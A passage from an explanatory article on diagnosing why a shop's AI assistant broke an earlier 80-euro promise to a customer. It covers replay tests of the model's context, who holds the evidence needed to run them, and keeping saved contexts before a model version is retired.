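The repeated runs of Monday's context described earlier show whether chance could explain the difference in the amount. If every run produces 80, the shop can remove the differences between Monday's and Thursday's contexts one at a time.

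The shop should check whether Monday's offer was in Thursday's context. If it was, the failure was at "used" or "obeyed". If it wasn't, the shop can add one line, "On Monday we promised this customer 80 euros", and run the call again. If the assistant now offers 80 euros, the system lost the promise at one of the links from "recorded" to "shown", and the logs should show which. If the assistant still offers 60, a better record would not have been enough.

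The inconsistency may have required both a variable amount and a lost promise, like the two steps in Shah's artificial case. If so, either a fixed price list or a record of the promise would have prevented it. The shop can fix one cause without deciding which was more important. The record is probably the better choice, because it would also protect promises unrelated to prices.

### Who can run the tests

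Most of these tests require the context of each call, and the people who notice a failure often do not have it.

| Who | What they usually hold | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The messages | Whether the same question gets the same answer |
| A shop that rents a finished assistant | The transcript and a few settings | Little more, unless the supplier shares its logs |
| A shop that built its own harness | Contexts, notes, search results and tool results | Every test of the context, and swaps of model and harness |
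| The model's provider | The weights and the serving software | Exact replay, and faults in routing or arithmetic |

A team with its own harness can therefore do nearly everything described above, but it cannot rule out a fault on the provider's servers. If a test gives different results from one day to the next with an identical context and a pinned model, the team can report this, but only the provider can find out why. The provider may also have trouble finding the cause, as Anthropic did when privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations.

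Evidence can also disappear when a provider retires the model version that produced the error, because nobody outside the provider can then run the original context on it. If the shop relies on the provider to store its conversations, it may not have a copy of the context either. The shop should save each context when it calls the model, decide how long it may keep the customer data in that context, and run the tests while the same model version is still available.
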